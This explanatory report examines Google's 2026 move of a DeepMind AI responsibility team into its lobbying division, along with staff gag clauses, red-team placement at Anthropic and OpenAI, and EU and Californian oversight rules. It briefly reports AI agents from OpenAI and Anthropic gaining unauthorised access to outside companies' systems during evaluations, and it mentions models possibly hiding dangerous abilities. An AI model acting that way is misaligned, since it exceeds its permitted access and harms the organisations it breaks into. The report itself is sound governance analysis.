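On 3 November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Google DeepMind employees in Britain were objecting to a contract clause that forbids them to criticise the company in public. The newspaper saw one contract in which the ban continued indefinitely after the employee left, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web (*Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, 2026). Two current employees told the *Post* anonymously that such terms make it harder to inform the public about the possible consequences of AI. One of them said that the public "wants to know and deserves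 to know" (quoted in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

The clause bans disparagement, although some accounts, including The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, call it a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). An NDA protects secrets, such as an unpublished test result, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it relies entirely on public facts. Deleting the clause, as the employees want, would let them warn the public in general terms. A former biology tester, for example, could argue in a newspaper that Google tests its models too hastily, but would probably still have no right to describe a confidential result.

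The dispute began when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, resigned on 20 October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts her reasons with those of researchers who have left AI companies for fear that AI will turn against humanity. Liguori then criticised Google publicly despite the clause. Colleagues reportedly checked their own contracts and found similar terms (Ette Media, *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'*, 2026).

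No account gives a number of signatures. The A.V. Club writes that researchers were "petitioning their bosses", but Spider's Web and Wilkins describe a discussion among employees rather than a petition. One employee estimated that dozens had taken part, some criticising the clause openly and others posting emoji that alluded to George Orwell's *1984*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed how many people the lifetime ban covers. It is also unclear whether the ban covers any member of King's team.

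*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive told British staff the company will not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google also told the *Post* that it had already removed the lifetime part from contracts for new employees. A spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and the company pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Breese presents the executive's statement as a concession that Liguori helped to bring about, but Spider's Web reports that Google describes non-enforcement as its existing practice.

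Employees with older contracts want Google to change those too. Their request is reasonable, because if Google only promises not to enforce a clause, later managers may decide to enforce it. Such a promise also does little for someone deciding whether to speak. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". One of the *Post*'s anonymous sources said of the clause: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." If Google does not intend to sue, it would lose very little by releasing former employees from the clause in writing.

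The reported concessions concern people who have left Google, so current employees still seem to be barred from criticising the company. That remaining restriction matters more to the AI responsibility team. A tester who believed that Google was about to release a dangerous model would have to resign before warning anyone publicly, and would then lose access to the evidence. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, even after they leave, but it does not protect every public criticism.

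Google has some legitimate interest in restraining its staff. Spider's Web points out that criticising an employer does not make an employee impartial. Employees may misjudge a risk or not know the whole story, and readers may give an insider's mistaken alarm more weight than it deserves. This is a fair argument for asking current employees to raise a concern internally first, but a poor one for a lifetime ban, since the company can still answer its critics and use confidentiality terms to protect actual secrets.

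### Dissent over military work

Earlier in 2026, Google employees objected to the company's military contracts. These disputes began before the transfer and did not concern the AI responsibility team, but they show how the company handled criticism from its staff.

The London employees who sought union recognition in May wanted independent ethics oversight and protection for whistleblowers. *Fortune* (2026) reported that they considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. One employee who knew about the plan hoped it would help Google's leaders "grow a spine" in defending the principles they had publicly endorsed.

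On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks could still lead to union representation, but Google's spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", the standard subjects of compulsory union recognition in Britain. Even if the unions won recognition on those terms, Google would not have to negotiate with them over an ethics body. Whistleblower protection would be the more useful of the two demands for King's testers, because it could cover them in either division, whereas an ethics body that reviewed military contracts might never see a test result.

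Liguori's experience suggests that some managers did not welcome discussion. She told Breese that a senior manager had refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, in a team meeting. She said that when she shared news articles about it on internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that, while still employed, she told Bloomberg that the company responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad".

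The most detailed account of internal dissent comes from Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes how he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, in February 2026 to object to the company's business with US immigration authorities. None of them replied. Later that month, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner feared that Google would agree and posted his objections on an internal channel, where one message received more than 125 heart reactions. He and a few friends also wrote a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures in a day or two.

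Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he writes that Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees gave it an initial review, but the senior staff never replied. Google signed the deal a few weeks later. Turner writes that Google never announced it internally and that he learned of it through a group on the messaging app Signal. He left on 9 June.

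Turner warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations, and Google's account may differ. Even by his own telling, he had considerable freedom to object. He wrote directly to the chief executive, organised a petition and had lunch with Dean, who also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. But nobody had to answer him. When Google cites its internal channels, it is useful to ask whether the recipient must reply in writing by a set date.

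King's testers are probably better placed than Turner was. Turner was asking Google to turn down a contract on moral grounds, and the company's managers were free to disagree. A test result that crosses an alert threshold is harder to ignore because it triggers a response under Google's own safety policy. But if a finding falls outside the policy, such as an unexpected effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, a tester might have little more leverage than Turner had.

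*Fortune* (2026) reported that Turner also criticised the Pentagon deal on X while still an employee. But he appears to have worked in California, and the *Post* found the lifetime ban in a British contract, so his example doesn't show that colleagues in London could safely have done the same. He concluded that society should rely less on principled individuals and more on binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies "that cannot be quietly dissolved".

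### When secrecy is justified

There are good reasons not to publish everything that King's team finds. Suppose testers discover that a Gemini model can help an amateur complete a step where attempts to make a toxin usually fail. A full paper would include the testers' questions and the model's answers, which together might amount to instructions. An attacker could learn where to seek the model's help even from a shorter version that only identified the step. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test for later models.

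Biologists have also faced this problem. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that two research groups leave the methods out of papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Other scientists objected that they needed the details to watch for dangerous strains in nature. After the researchers revised the papers, the board changed its advice in March 2012, and both papers came out in full. Any reviewers of King's CBRN papers would sometimes disagree about what was safe to publish, as these experts did.

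The danger usually lies in the details, though, and Google can disclose a result without them, as it did with the alert-threshold result for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In a case like the toxin test, it could also publish how many specialists graded the answers, whether they disagreed, how long they had and what the company did next. None of this would help someone make a weapon. Google could give the full record to a government institute, whose cleared staff could check whether the public summary was fair.

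Temporary secrecy can also be justified. If testers find a way round Gemini's safeguards, publishing the method before the developers have fixed the flaw would put people at risk. A delay with a fixed limit would address this, but an open-ended one would let managers keep an awkward finding secret by leaving the repair unfinished.

These arguments apply much less to the team's studies of how chatbots affect people. A finding that long conversations with Gemini make some users more isolated would give little help to an attacker, and parents and doctors could use it immediately. Researchers would need to protect their subjects' privacy, but they do that routinely. If the team stopped publishing these studies after the move, security concerns would be a weak explanation.

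### How to tell whether King keeps the promise

The simplest test is to count the team's papers before and after the transfer. This would reveal a complete shutdown but could easily miss a bias in what Google approves. Suppose the team finishes 20 studies in a year, ten with reassuring results and ten with alarming ones. Reviewers approve nine of the reassuring studies and four of the alarming ones, so 69% of the 13 published papers are reassuring, compared with half of the completed studies. If the team also published 13 papers the year before, the count would show no change.

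A more demanding test would look for papers that Google had reason to dislike. One paper reporting a serious weakness in a current Gemini model, published while the company was lobbying on a related law, would be better evidence than a dozen on testing methods. It would also help to know who can block a paper and on what grounds. King's promise would still mean a good deal if security specialists could remove hazardous details, but much less if lobbyists could veto a paper for being unhelpful, even if the team had the money and time to do the research.

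Papers from the autumn of 2026, like the Argon report, come too soon after the move to show whether it has affected the team's freedom to publish. Some would have passed through the laboratory's reviewers. If the six-month embargo still applies, a "strategic" paper that the team completed in early September 2026 would not appear until March 2027. Outsiders would also struggle to compile a list of the team's papers, because King is the only member the public accounts name. The Argon safety report cannot stand in for these papers, since Google publishes such reports under separate commitments.

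Google could make the promise checkable by publishing an annual list of the team's papers, along with the number of papers that reviewers delayed or refused and the general reason for each decision. It could do so without describing any of the refused work.

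## Where AI companies have placed their safety teams

Google put an AI review team in global affairs in 2022, almost four years before it announced the transfer of King's team. The earlier team, Responsible Innovation (RESIN), had about 30 members, who checked internal projects against the company's AI Principles. Its history is relevant to both the objectors' fear that working near policy staff harms safety research and Google's claim that bringing responsibility teams together strengthens them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also reorganised their safety researchers.

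### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Global affairs was involved in AI reviews almost from the start. In December 2018, six months after Google published the AI Principles, Kent Walker, who already ran the division, announced a formal process for reviewing projects, products and deals. VentureBeat reported that Google had completed more than 100 reviews by then, and that some had changed its plans. The company modified its research on automated lip reading and held off on selling general-purpose facial recognition. Walker had good reason to choose flattering examples, but Google did give up potential revenue by holding back a product.

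Google reported in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* that it had expanded RESIN and recently moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. It said the move was for "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". This is evidently the move into global affairs that alarmed some of the team's members, who feared that their work would shift towards protecting Google.

The same document describes how reviewers handled Parti and Imagen, two models that generate images from text. Reviewers expected people to use them for deepfakes, so Google at first blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the ban to allow non-photorealistic images of people, but did not release Imagen to the public because it still reproduced social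 stereotypes.

A year later, with RESIN in global affairs, the reviewers weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefits of generated images for small businesses. This time Google chose to release the technology, with strict testing and filters. The filters had improved and rivals had released popular image generators by then, so Google would probably have been under pressure to release its own whichever department the reviewers were in. A critic could still see the decision as the tilt that the team's members had feared.

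In January 2024 Google split the team. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and another influential member, Sara Tangdall, left suddenly. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, 10% of the team, which would be about three people, stayed in RESIN, and the rest moved to Trust and Safety. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* also places Trust and Safety within global affairs, and reports that employees questioned whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly. That April, Google wrote that such moves created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level".

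Most of RESIN's members therefore moved to a new team in the same division. The split is weak evidence about the effect of moving researchers closer to lobbyists, because these researchers had already been in the lobbyists' division for more than a year. But the split makes Google's explanation of the 2026 transfer more credible, because global affairs already had people who reviewed and tested AI.

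### What became of the reviews

The number of reviews grew quickly after RESIN joined global affairs. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company more than doubled its AI Principles reviews that year, to over 500. Most were of plans to build generative AI into products and services. RESIN's 30 members would have completed about 17 each if they had handled them all, but some product areas had their own reviewers.

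The division's managers evidently did not stop the reviews, but their total number is a poor measure of rigour. A reviewer can approve a project quickly and with little scrutiny, and the boom in generative AI would have brought in more projects under any manager. The number of projects that reviewers blocked or changed would be a far more useful measure.

Google was also making the reviews part of its general system for managing business risks. Product teams would do more of the early checking, and a company-wide process would compare new designs with the law and the AI Principles before launch. By the time Google split RESIN, the reviews depended less on one small team.

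The reviews continued in some form after the split. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes launch requirements and executives who examine test results before approving a release. A year later, Google described central expert reviews for applications, alongside the DeepMind forum that approves models. But it does not appear to have published a total comparable to the 500 since 2023, so outsiders can no longer track even how many reviews take place.

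Google's red-teaming figures are also consistent with its April 2024 claim that it was investing more in testing. In February 2025 the company reported that its Content Adversarial Red Team had carried out more than 150 exercises, and it later reported more than 350 for 2025 alone. Google did not state what period the first figure covers, so the rate of growth is uncertain. It has also not said which division the team belongs to. Trust and Safety is a reasonable guess, since its head, Laurie Richardson, wrote the forewords to both reports.

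### The promise of 200 researchers

King said her team would keep its current number of staff. Google had earlier promised to expand its responsible AI group. In May 2021, Marian Croak, who led the group, announced at a *Wall Street Journal* event that it would double to 200 researchers over the coming years. Mickle (2021) reported in *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* that Croak also said Pichai had committed to a larger operating budget for a team that checks code and products for discrimination.

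Google needed good news about the group because it had recently parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google denies dismissing them over the paper. Croak gave no timetable, and a Google representative had no further details when reporters asked about the money, according to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021).

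Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) quotes Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team, as saying of the promised doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Google declined to provide staffing or funding figures. Croak replied only that the company was continuing to grow its responsible AI teams and increase its investment in them.

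Hanna was not a neutral source, having left in February 2022 to join an institute that Gebru founded. One year was also too soon to say that Google had broken a promise for "the coming years". But Google could have responded by giving the group's size, and it is still unclear whether the group ever reached 200. King's assurance could also go unverified. A promise to keep about 90 people is much easier to check, but only if Google publishes the team's size from time to time.

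Staff numbers may matter less than they appear to. Dylan Baker, an engineer who left the Ethical AI team when Hanna did, told Tech Brew that extra money for the team was "not changing the power dynamics at all", because Google could still dismiss everyone the next day. Hanna also said the process for approving papers was arduous and arbitrary, and that a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it. King's team could keep all its staff and still find its work harder to publish.

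### The argument for joining teams together

Google has argued several times for bringing its responsibility teams together. In February 2021 it put its scattered responsible AI groups under Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the reorganisation as an attempt to stabilise the groups after months of turmoil. The new organisation combined five or six teams. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product, told Tech Brew that combining them gave the teams shared goals, better communication and more visibility to senior leaders.

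Doshi's most concrete example was model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails. Separate teams had worked out how to write them, and a combined organisation could build tools to produce them automatically across the company. This benefit is plausible, and a small team would struggle to achieve it alone.

But combining the teams did not give them authority over the rest of Google. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer in the combined organisation, told Tech Brew that product teams did not have to ask it for an ethics review, and that its staff had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve the product. Exceptions included YouTube, whose staff sought advice because they heard from customers when something went wrong. Lemoine, whom Google had just put on leave, still thought the company was heading in the right direction.

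In 2026, the argument is strongest for the half of King's team that studies chatbot users. If these researchers found that Gemini harmed some teenagers, Trust and Safety could help turn the finding into a rule for the chatbot app, and sharing a boss might save the two teams months of negotiation. The CBRN testers would gain less, because many of the safeguards they would ask for require changes to Gemini's training, and the people who train it remain in Google DeepMind.

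The transfer moves King's team closer to Trust and Safety, which fits Google's description of it as "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together", but further from the safety researchers who study Gemini's behaviour and were due to stay in the laboratory. Those researchers may be more useful than Trust and Safety staff to a tester who suspects that a model is hiding a dangerous ability.

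Combining teams can also remove a second chance to catch a mistake. In a hypothetical case where two separate teams each have a 60% chance of noticing a danger, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will notice it 84% of the time. A combined team would have to be much better than either to match that. The loss would be small at Google if the two groups test for different things, as they mostly seem to, but larger if global affairs later merged overlapping tests to save money.

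The two groups were able to cooperate to some extent while in separate divisions. In February, six months before the *Journal*'s story, Richardson, as head of Trust and Safety, and King, as the DeepMind vice-president for responsibility, jointly introduced the company's annual account of its safety work, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). The groups may have worked together so well that a merger seemed natural, or there may have been friction that outsiders did not see. Google has not explained what being in separate divisions prevented them from doing.

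Google's record is another reason for caution. Between February 2021 and August 2026, it reorganised or announced plans to reorganise some of its responsibility teams at least five times, usually saying it was bringing people closer together or centralising control. Each move may have been sensible when Google made it, but researchers lose contacts and time whenever they get new managers. The repeated changes also suggest that Google has not found an arrangement it is satisfied with.

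### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the arrangement closest to Google's plan. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, described the Frontier Red Team, a group of about 15 researchers who tested Claude for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The team worked in the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. According to Goldman, comparable testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to research and technical security.

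Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision". The team was supposed to produce evidence for public debate as well as for the company's own choices, and it had an explicit duty to publicise its findings. Anthropic presented closeness to policy staff as a reason to publish more, which is almost the opposite of what the objectors at Google fear.

Outsiders told Goldman that the arrangement also served Anthropic's interests. Jen Weedon, a lecturer at Columbia University who researches red-teaming, said a red team's position in a company shapes its incentives, and she thought putting this one under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using safety fears to win rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie". Clark expected the team's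 work to eventually expand the market for AI, but said its main purpose was to learn about safety.

The team's assessments led Anthropic to launch Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, including tighter protection of the model's weights and filters against questions about chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this precautionary and provisional. Such safeguards cost money and annoy some legitimate users, so testers in a policy division can evidently produce findings that inconvenience their employer.

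In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new body, the Anthropic Institute, together with its economists and the researchers who study Claude's effects on society. Anthropic said the institute's goal was to tell the world what the company was learning about the challenges of powerful AI. Clark led it under a new title, Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that the institute had around 30 staff. At the same time, Anthropic announced that it was expanding its Public Policy team, which eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* lists separately from the three research groups.

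Like Google, Anthropic combined related teams, but it gave them their own research institute. Google planned to put its testers directly into the division that lobbies. The difference is easy to overstate, because the former head of policy still ran Anthropic's testers, and the company did not say it moved them to protect their independence.

The team has continued to publish. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident nine days earlier, which made staying silent riskier. By December, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 39 posts from the team, compared with 35 from the interpretability researchers and 50 from the alignment researchers. The counts cover different periods and mix short announcements with long studies, but they give no sign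 that policy managers have silenced the team.

Anthropic's example supports Google's plan less than it seems to. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is dangerous and that governments should prepare for it, so an alarming test result usually helps its lobbyists. The same result would be awkward for a company trying to persuade legislators not to regulate it. The main risk is therefore that policy managers will encourage testers to exaggerate dangers at Anthropic and to play them down at Google. A policy division can work well for testers as long as their findings support its case, and Anthropic's record mostly comes from that situation.

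The teams also have different histories. Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, helped found it in 2022 and built it up in a much smaller company, where testers could more easily know the developers. King's team is about six times as large as the group Goldman described and has to preserve contacts it made in another division. The teams may also no longer do the same work, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, as of November 2026, lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems as the team's subjects and no longer names biology.

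### OpenAI's economists

The best-known complaint that a company's research was turning into advocacy comes from OpenAI and concerns jobs rather than dangerous models. Tom Cunningham, a member of the economic research team, left in September 2025 and described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays WIRED's reporting, says that at least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred favourable findings, including a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

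Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI released AI as well as studying it, Kwon wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Read generously, this means the company should work on solutions before it publicises a problem. It could also justify holding back almost any unwelcome paper until a solution exists. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist.

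This case is good evidence that researchers can feel pressure to support their employer's public arguments. It is less useful for deciding where to place them, because eWeek does not specify whom the economists reported to. The pressure may have come from policy staff, senior executives or the researchers' own managers. eWeek also does not identify a finished paper that OpenAI blocked. The closest parallel at Google is the studies of chatbot users, which can also embarrass a company without triggering any clause in its safety policy.

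### Three teams that OpenAI broke up

OpenAI has also disbanded three teams that worked on the long-term dangers or purpose of its technology. Two had names that referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or to the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

| Team | Its job | When it ended | What happened to the staff |
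|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI more capable than people | 2024 | Those who stayed joined other research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | October 2024 | They went to several teams, and its economists moved separately |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | February 2026 | All seven members went to other teams |

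These cases bear mainly on the claim about joining teams together, because OpenAI did roughly the opposite and spread its specialists across other teams. A safety researcher who sits with product developers may influence them every day, while a separate team can end up writing reports that nobody reads. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) presents the end of Mission Alignment as part of an effort to integrate safety and mission work into research and products. But spreading researchers out risks leaving nobody responsible for safety as a whole, and their new managers may give them more urgent work.

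It is hard to tell which effect was larger. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, before the company broke up AGI Readiness. Sources had also told the magazine that OpenAI's testers got only nine days to examine its GPT-4o model before launch. If safety work was weakening, the decline began while at least one of the separate teams still existed. According to eWeek, Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, complained when he left that it was difficult to publish on some important subjects, so the team did not have full freedom either.

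OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is the least relevant of the three. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group whose task was to promote the company's mission. OpenAI gave the group's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. Losing seven people who explained the mission would not necessarily weaken the company's model testing. Some headlines called the group a safety team, which made the change sound more like Google's transfer than it was.

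### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Only two of these teams, RESIN and the Frontier Red Team, clearly worked in a policy division. RESIN reviewed product plans, while the Frontier Red Team attacked finished or nearly finished models. Their companies had different politics, and neither has published enough to compare the quality of its team's work before and after a move. Even a large effect of placement would be hard to detect from two cases.

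The known cases are also the ones that journalists chose to report. Suppose that companies move 40 safety teams, half into policy divisions and half elsewhere, and that ten moves in each group turn out badly, so placement makes no difference. Because lobbying makes a good headline, journalists report eight of the ten bad moves into policy divisions but only three of the ten bad moves elsewhere, along with one successful move of each kind. Among the reported moves, eight of nine into policy divisions (89%) went badly, compared with three of four elsewhere (75%). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much selective reporting distorts the real record. Safety teams that work beside lobbyists for years without a resignation or a leaked email rarely appear in it.

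Most of the moves also coincided with other upheavals. Google combined its ethics researchers under Croak after losing Gebru and during the dispute with Mitchell, and it split RESIN as Gennai left. OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness within weeks of chief technology officer Mira Murati's departure. The 2026 transfer became public three weeks after Google DeepMind changed leaders, and Axios reported that several colleagues were leaving with Dean for a new company in which Google would invest. If King's team does worse in 2027, the cause could be the new chief, the departures or the pressure to catch up with rivals.

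Where a company places a team may reflect what its leaders already wanted from the team, rather than determine how the team behaves. A company that wants its testers to speak publicly may put them with policy staff, as Clark says Anthropic did, and those testers would probably have published a lot under any manager. A company that has lost interest in a team may move it somewhere convenient.

Google can study the effect of the move better than outsiders can. It moved RESIN into global affairs in 2022 and counted the team's reviews before and after, so it probably still has the records. It could compare how often reviewers asked for changes to similar projects in 2021 and 2023, and how often product teams made those changes. The growth of generative AI would complicate the comparison, but a sharp fall in either rate would give the objectors much better evidence than they have now.

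## Checks on Google from outside the company

If the move to global affairs weakens King's team, people outside Google might still catch some of the dangers it misses. Regulators in Brussels and California gained powers over the company's safety work in 2026, and several outside organizations have tested Gemini models. How much protection these outsiders offer depends on how well they can work without a strong team inside Google.

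### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers that could cause large-scale harm. The EU's code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

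The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google as a signatory. Google signed with reservations, and its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* expresses concern about "steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets". Kroet (2025) attributes this statement to Kent Walker, whose division was to receive the AI responsibility team a year later.

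Signatories must assign four jobs to people with suitable authority. The code sets out a model arrangement, and a company that adopts all of it can presume that it has met this requirement. Google has not published its own assignments, so the last column of this table is guesswork:

| Job | Who holds it in the model arrangement | Who might hold it at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body | A committee of Alphabet's board |
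| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products | Kavukcuoglu |
| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or products | King or Walker |
| Assuring the board that the system is adequate | A head of internal audit, or similar | Alphabet's chief internal auditor |

The rule about monitoring helps Google's case. While King's team was in the laboratory, the most senior executive above it also ran research and product development, so he could not have held the monitoring job under the model arrangement. King might have qualified in either division, since the rule restricts the duties of the person in charge and does not mention that person's boss. Still, the transfer makes it easier for Google to separate monitoring from development at every level of management. Google has not given this as a reason for the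 move.

The code's drafters were evidently less worried about lobbyists. Their examples of activities that must be kept separate from monitoring are research and product development, and lobbying does not obviously belong with these because it does not make a model more dangerous. A company could therefore put the same executive in charge of monitoring and lobbying. The code does list "sufficient independence" for risk assessors as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but only as an example, so a regulator would find it hard to build a case on it.

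The code requires the company's top management to make sure that people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. King's reported assurances are similar, so she may partly have been promising what Google already owed under the code. In a report on each model, Google must also tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, what access and resources it gave its internal testers. The office may therefore be able to check King's promise of access, even though the public can't.

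The code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, unless the model is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control, and they should get adequate access, information and time. The company must explain to the AI Office why it chose them.

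After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. King's staff have no comparable public guarantee for their own papers.

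### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about a month before the planned transfer. The office can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. According to The Next Web, the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information.

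Large fines are unlikely to come quickly. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves formal powers for when those discussions are not enough. The office may also lack the staff to look closely. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and says even fewer independent people are qualified to test them. A panel of 60 independent experts now supports the office, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but it had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began.

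Another weakness is that the code lets Google submit its report on a model as late as the day of release, or up to 15 business days afterwards if the AI Office trusts its good faith and has an interim version. Officials who rely on these reports may first learn of a dangerous ability when people are already using the model. The Next Web also reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the region, but officials would need to know that a particular unreleased model was worth evaluating.

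The office's first known targets are OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026, after the two companies' AI agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers that conduct. Regulators still arguing over actual break-ins will probably not prioritize a change in one team's management at Google.

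### California's SB 53

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the procedures. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

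The law leaves the substance largely to the company, so a developer could apparently comply by writing that it uses outside evaluators when it sees fit, which is close to what Google's framework already provides. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for Alphabet. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether they had followed their own safety protocols and sent a summary to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

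SB 53's whistleblower protections are more useful to King's team. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the CBRN testers. A company may not use a contract or a threat of retaliation to stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law's main duties or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive that report.

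The law has large gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A researcher who found that Gemini was gradually making thousands of users more isolated would have no claim under this part of the law. The section also does not protect disclosures to journalists, and it is doubtful that a Californian employment law would help team members in London.

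### Whether Google had to explain the move

Neither set of rules clearly required Google to disclose or justify the new reporting line, and any explanation the EU's code required would have gone mainly to officials.

Under the code, a company's framework must describe how it has divided responsibility for systemic risk. The company must keep the description up to date, record how and why it made each change, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving an update. If the framework Google gave the AI Office identifies King's team as part of Google DeepMind, Google should have corrected it and given a reason. But the code doesn't specify that the description must name teams or their managers. Google's published framework refers to "the appropriate governance function", which remains accurate wherever the testers work. The AI Office may have a more detailed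 version, but the public is entitled at most to a summary.

A signatory must also reassess its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, has become materially weaker. The objectors might think the transfer meets this test, but Google presumably does not, since it says the move strengthens its safety work.

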